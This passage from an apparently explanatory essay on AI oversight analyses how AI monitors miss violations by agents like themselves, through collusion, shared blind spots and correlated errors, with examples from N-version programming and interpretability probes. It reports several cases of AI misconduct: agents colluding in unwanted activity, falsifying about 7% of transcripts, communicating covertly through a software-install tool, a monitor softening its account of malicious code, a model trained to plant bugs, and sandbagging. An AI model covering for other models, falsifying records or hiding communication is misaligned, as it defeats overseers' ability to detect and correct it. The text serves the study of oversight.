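Sol's analysis ran to more than a thousand pages and contained errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One Sol agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also often adopted the perspective of the agent under review without questioning it. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive.

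Albergotti (2026) recounts in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that a second AI analyst then suggested the first might have overstated the problem. One of its reasons was that the attacker had received "approval from the board". This was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol in a lie, but they are not confident that they would have. Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and reading the transcripts might have made it more likely to do so again. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments, and the investigators could not exclude subtler changes. Their finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people therefore depends partly on Sol's account.

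Collusion is only one possible explanation for Sol's charitable summaries. Models are lenient towards their own output without any intent to deceive, and any reader who spends a long time on one side's reasoning may start to accept it. The main set of transcripts can be used to test for favouritism, since 122 came from Sol and 1,074 from the research model. If Sol excused its own copies more often than it excused the research model for similar conduct, favouritism would become more likely. If it excused both equally often, the cause might be the reasoning in the transcripts, or a loyalty that extends to both models.

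The investigators believe that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes, but that they could not have done the work in six days without AI. Sol helped them find events that they could then check themselves. Its work is much weaker evidence that something did not happen.

### Anthropic's case against collusion

Anthropic had considered the same risk three months earlier, in its April 2026 risk report. Claude models had graded, monitored and scored Claude Mythos Preview during its training and testing, so they could have concealed its faults. Under the heading "Limited opportunity for collusion", Anthropic judged this unlikely for two reasons.

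Anthropic's researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by text search, or in other ways that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important cases that the models had missed and no sign that a model had deliberately tampered with scores. They had also staged a few situations in which a misaligned monitor might overlook bad behaviour by another instance of the same model, and saw nothing worrying.

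The manual reading is the stronger evidence because it does not rely on the models' honesty, but it is limited by sample size. If the researchers had read 100 randomly chosen transcripts and found no concealed fault, the rate of concealment across all transcripts could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. Routine collusion would then be unlikely, but the models could still collude on a few important occasions. Manual reading would also have been much harder in the Hugging Face case because the transcripts were so long.

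The staged situations provide weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that models wrote them, that they were probably not very realistic, and that another Claude model, Opus 4.6, did most of the grading. If related models protect one another, Opus 4.6 might have protected the models it graded.

Both kinds of evidence show only that the researchers saw no sign of collusion, not that the opportunity for it was limited. OpenAI had also meant to keep its agents apart, but they found a way to communicate through a tool for installing software. Anthropic's report describes a model that the company had trained to introduce bugs only after it had worked through several sessions that shared a memory file. The alignment audit failed to detect it, although separate monitoring did. Two copies of the purchasing agent could similarly use a shared notes folder, with one leaving instructions that the other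 acts on days later.

The Hugging Face case involved another company's models, so it is not evidence that Claude models collude. But it does make directly comparing how well a monitor catches its copies and other models more valuable than another search for warning signs. A company could give its monitor realistic logs with known violations, half by copies of the monitor and half by an unrelated model, matched for difficulty. If the monitor caught 90% of the unrelated model's violations but only 70% of its copies', the company would know not to let it review its copies, whether or not the difference was deliberate.

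## Blind spots shared by searcher and target

A monitor can miss violations by its copies even when it isn't trying to protect them. Suppose the purchasing agent receives a German invoice for "€1.250", which means 1,250 euros. It learned mostly from English text, where a full stop marks decimals, so it reads the amount as 1 euro and 25 cents and pays without approval. A copy that reviews the log makes the same mistake and passes the payment. This is a *shared blind spot*, a kind of violation that the target commits and the searcher misses for the same reason. Better incentives would not have helped, because the copy was already doing its best and was not hiding anything.

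### How much dependence costs

Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 5% of situations and the searcher misses 10% of breaches in general. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the searcher misses a breach in 0.5% of situations (0.05 × 0.10). If it instead misses 60% of the breaches this agent commits, the figure is 3%, six times as high.

In general, let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the target breaks the rule in situation *x*, and *m*(*x*) the probability that the searcher would miss a breach there. Averaged over all situations,

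share with an unseen violation = (average of *f*) × (average of *m*) + Cov(*f*, *m*).

The last term, the *covariance*, is positive when the searcher does worst in the situations where the target does worst. In the example, the first term is 0.5% and the covariance adds 2.5 percentage points.

An ordinary test of the searcher would not reveal this. If the company planted breaches evenly across all situations, the searcher could find 90% of them and still miss 60% of the agent's own breaches, because it would miss only about 7% of those planted in situations the agent handles correctly. Breaches discovered through bank statements or customer complaints would make a better test.

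Covariance can arise even between systems with nothing in common, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose one invoice in ten is hard. The agent breaks the rule on 1% of easy invoices and 41% of hard ones, and the searcher misses 5% of breaches on easy invoices and 55% on hard ones. The averages are still 5% and 10%, and the errors are independent within each group, yet 2.3% of invoices lead to a breach that the searcher misses. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues apply this reasoning to combinations of fault-finding methods in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They also show that methods chosen for their different weaknesses can do better than independent ones, which corresponds to a negative covariance.

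### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make critical software more reliable, they had separate teams write the same program and combined the versions' outputs by vote, a practice called *N-version programming*. Their reliability calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more. Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten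 times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one version. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Versions from both universities contained shared faults, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them.

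Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or testing may remove individual slips and leave shared misconceptions behind. Repeated reviews by one model could likewise leave mostly the violations it can't detect.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that redundancy is useless. They advised engineers to include dependent errors when calculating reliability, and to wait for more evidence before using the method where lives are at stake. They also pointed out that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them, rather than counting on chance to make components fail differently. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that diverse versions help but no agreement on how much.

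In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. Five agent systems running 23 models produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Changing the agent or the language didn't remove the overlap. Many of the faulty programs drew the circle that passes through three points, although the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

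Voting still helped. Groups of three programs averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs, and the worst group had 419 failures, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Within each language, the number of tests that two or more programs failed was also 419. Voting removed the large failures of individual programs but not the mistake that several programs shared.

### Language models err alike

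When two language models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

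Two models were more likely to agree if they shared a developer, but also if they were more accurate. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about two percentage points, while having both models one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by more than 13. On the second leaderboard, the two effects were about equal. A company that replaces its reviewer with a better model from another developer may therefore gain little independence.

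Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. On questions with four options, two models that are each 80% accurate would, by chance, both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong answer about 1% of the time. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, *κ* is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.42. A value of zero means they are no more alike than unrelated models. The full version compares the probabilities that the models assign to every option, so it also reflects their confidence.

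Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Newer models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For ten smaller open models and prompts, the average correlation was about 0.2.

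A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The three leading models count as about 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families counted as 2.2. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges. At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of such models would count as only about 2.6 independent judges.

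Human annotators provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task, but they had an advantage because the majority vote of 100 people defined the right answer.

Some pairs of models seem to make different errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while those of several other models averaged 0.90. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts of real events, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. Different model versions and scoring methods may explain part of the gap. A company should measure how independent the two models' errors are on the task for which it needs the second model.

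### What similarity does to a judge

A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong when they would have got the question wrong themselves. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and that a large Llama model was right 67% of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

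Judges also rate familiar writing more highly. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how judges from four families of open models rated the same answers, so that differences in answer quality couldn't be mistaken for favouritism. Each family rated its own answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more favourably than the other families did. Much of this preference was associated with how likely the judge would have been to write the same words.

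In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but the models still preferred their own output to better human work. If such a model reviewed the purchasing agent's records and a bookkeeper's, it might well send back the bookkeeper's for correction even if the agent's were worse.

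Adding judges to a panel does not expose an error they all share. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, such an error shifts the panel's average without making the judges disagree. Finding it requires evidence from outside the panel.

### Four sources and what removes them

Which outside evidence helps depends on where the blind spot comes from.

| Source | Fresh context | Another model family | A person | An executable test |
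|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common training data | No | Sometimes | Usually | Yes, if the expected result comes from elsewhere |
| Common misreading of the rule | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, if they set the rule | Not if its author misread the rule too |
| Missing knowledge of the world | Only with the missing fact | Only if it has the fact | Only if they have the fact | Yes, if it uses the right records |
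| Judge trained on the same preferences | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, for whatever it can check |

The German invoice is a case of *common training data*. The same model would read the invoice the same way in a new conversation. A model from another family helps only if it learned the German convention better. A bookkeeper in Munich would spot the mistake. A program that compares the bank statement with the list of approvals would also reveal it, because the bank statement doesn't depend on how any model reads a full stop.

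The split chair order could come from a *shared misreading of the rule*. Another model given the same unclear sentence may also apply the $500 limit to each payment. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, an ambiguous passage about angles caused some of the failures. A test or formal specification written from the misreading repeats it. Asking the manager whether the two $400 orders are allowed would settle the question. However, clearer wording removes only this source of shared errors. Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification after an earlier experiment, and they attributed none of the common faults they had examined to the specification.

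*Missing knowledge* has little to do with how well a model reasons. Suppose the agent emails a list of customers to someone called Hartmann. Whether this breaks the rule depends on whether Hartmann works for the company or for a courier, which the email does not show. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that saw only an answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, because the error could be found only by comparing the answer with a source passage the judge had not seen. Supplying the staff directory would help the purchasing company more than having a second model read the same email.

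Finally, the *judge may have learned the same preferences* as the agent. If training rewarded both for confident, well-organised reports, the judge may accept a polished but false claim that the agent checked an invoice. A fresh context makes a model less lenient towards its own earlier words but doesn't change its preferences about style. A judge from another model family avoids the bias towards related models, but may prefer the same style. Human review only partly solves the problem, because developers commonly train models on human ratings, so a report that persuades the judge may persuade a manager too. Style doesn't affect a program that checks the log to see whether the agent ever opened the invoice.

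The source of a shared blind spot is often hard to identify. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a second kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one judge of the second kind, even after being told to avoid the overly literal reading that the judge's maker had warned about. Shared training, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters could each have contributed, and the data could not show which did. A company that can't identify the source has reason to start with executable tests, because they help against the most sources, and to get the tests' expected results from the person who set the rule.

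### Evidence from inside the model

Every check described so far examines what the agent did or wrote. A developer can also examine its *activations*, the numbers that a neural network computes to produce each word. For example, the developer can record activations while a model knowingly breaks a rule and while it follows one, then train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to tell the two apart. Other tools translate activations into ordinary text.

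In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) described how Anthropic's researchers had moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that can soon improve safety. Translation into text is proving workable, and Anthropic's production monitors build on it, but the team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence. The need for them is growing as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

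Internal evidence seems better suited to detecting concealment than honest mistakes. If the agent hides the customer table in an image and recognises that this is forbidden, its activations may reflect that recognition even if its words don't. If it misreads "€1.250" as €1.25, there is no deception for a probe to detect. A probe for a simpler fact might still help. For example, it might detect that the agent represents two orders as parts of one purchase, even if the agent fails to see that the limit applies to their sum.

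The tools can also fail. In the UK auditing game, internal activity gave a clear signal for one sandbagging model but no usable signal for the other. If a related model reads the translated text, it may share the blind spot the company was trying to avoid.

Even an unreliable monitor can be valuable if it fails on different cases from the searcher. The searcher that misses 60% of the agent's violations leaves an undetected violation in 3% of situations. Adding a monitor that catches only half of the violations, with misses unrelated to the searcher's, would cut this to 1.5%. Adding a second copy of the searcher that catches one in twelve of the remaining violations would cut it only to 2.75%.

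### A different searcher or a stronger one?

A different model can be a worse choice if it is a much weaker searcher. Suppose a weaker, unrelated searcher misses 40% of all violations, including 40% of the agent's own. Used alone, it leaves an undetected violation in 2% of situations, compared with 3% for the similar searcher. If it missed 80%, the figure would be 4%, which is worse than the similar searcher's. Weak attackers did miss many failures in Panfilov and colleagues' tests.

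Hossain and colleagues had different groups of judges vote on the same pairs of answers, drawn from a general dataset (RewardBench) and a safety dataset (PKU-SafeRLHF).

| Group of judges | Effective number, general set | Correct votes, general set | Correct votes, safety set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

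The strong trio did best on the general set, where the leading models were far more accurate, despite its shared errors. The mixed group did best on the safety set, where the leading models had little advantage. The trio and the mixed group differed by ten pairs or fewer on each set, so those differences could be due to chance, but the trio's large lead over the small models on the general set could not be.

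The effective number can also overstate the value of a weak judge. A judge that answered at random would raise the effective number because its errors would be unrelated to the other judges' errors, but it would contribute no information. Independence is useful only if the judge is right more often than chance.

Weaker models sometimes have knowledge that stronger ones lack. Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes, even after allowing for the gap in accuracy. A larger model trained on a small model's labels also correctly answered 42% of the questions that the small model got right and that the larger model got wrong even when trained on correct answers.

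Only one searcher has to find a violation, so weak searchers can't overrule a strong one the way weak judges can in a vote. If the similar searcher misses 60% of the agent's violations and the weaker one independently misses 40%, together they miss only 24%, and the share of situations with an unseen breach falls to 1.2%. Anthropic's comparison of Anvil with human testers suggests that such gains are realistic. The humans used 18 strategies that Anvil never tried, though the jailbreaks they found were less severe.

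For customer records, where a person has to check each report, a weaker searcher that raises many false alarms could take up time better spent on the stronger searcher's reports.
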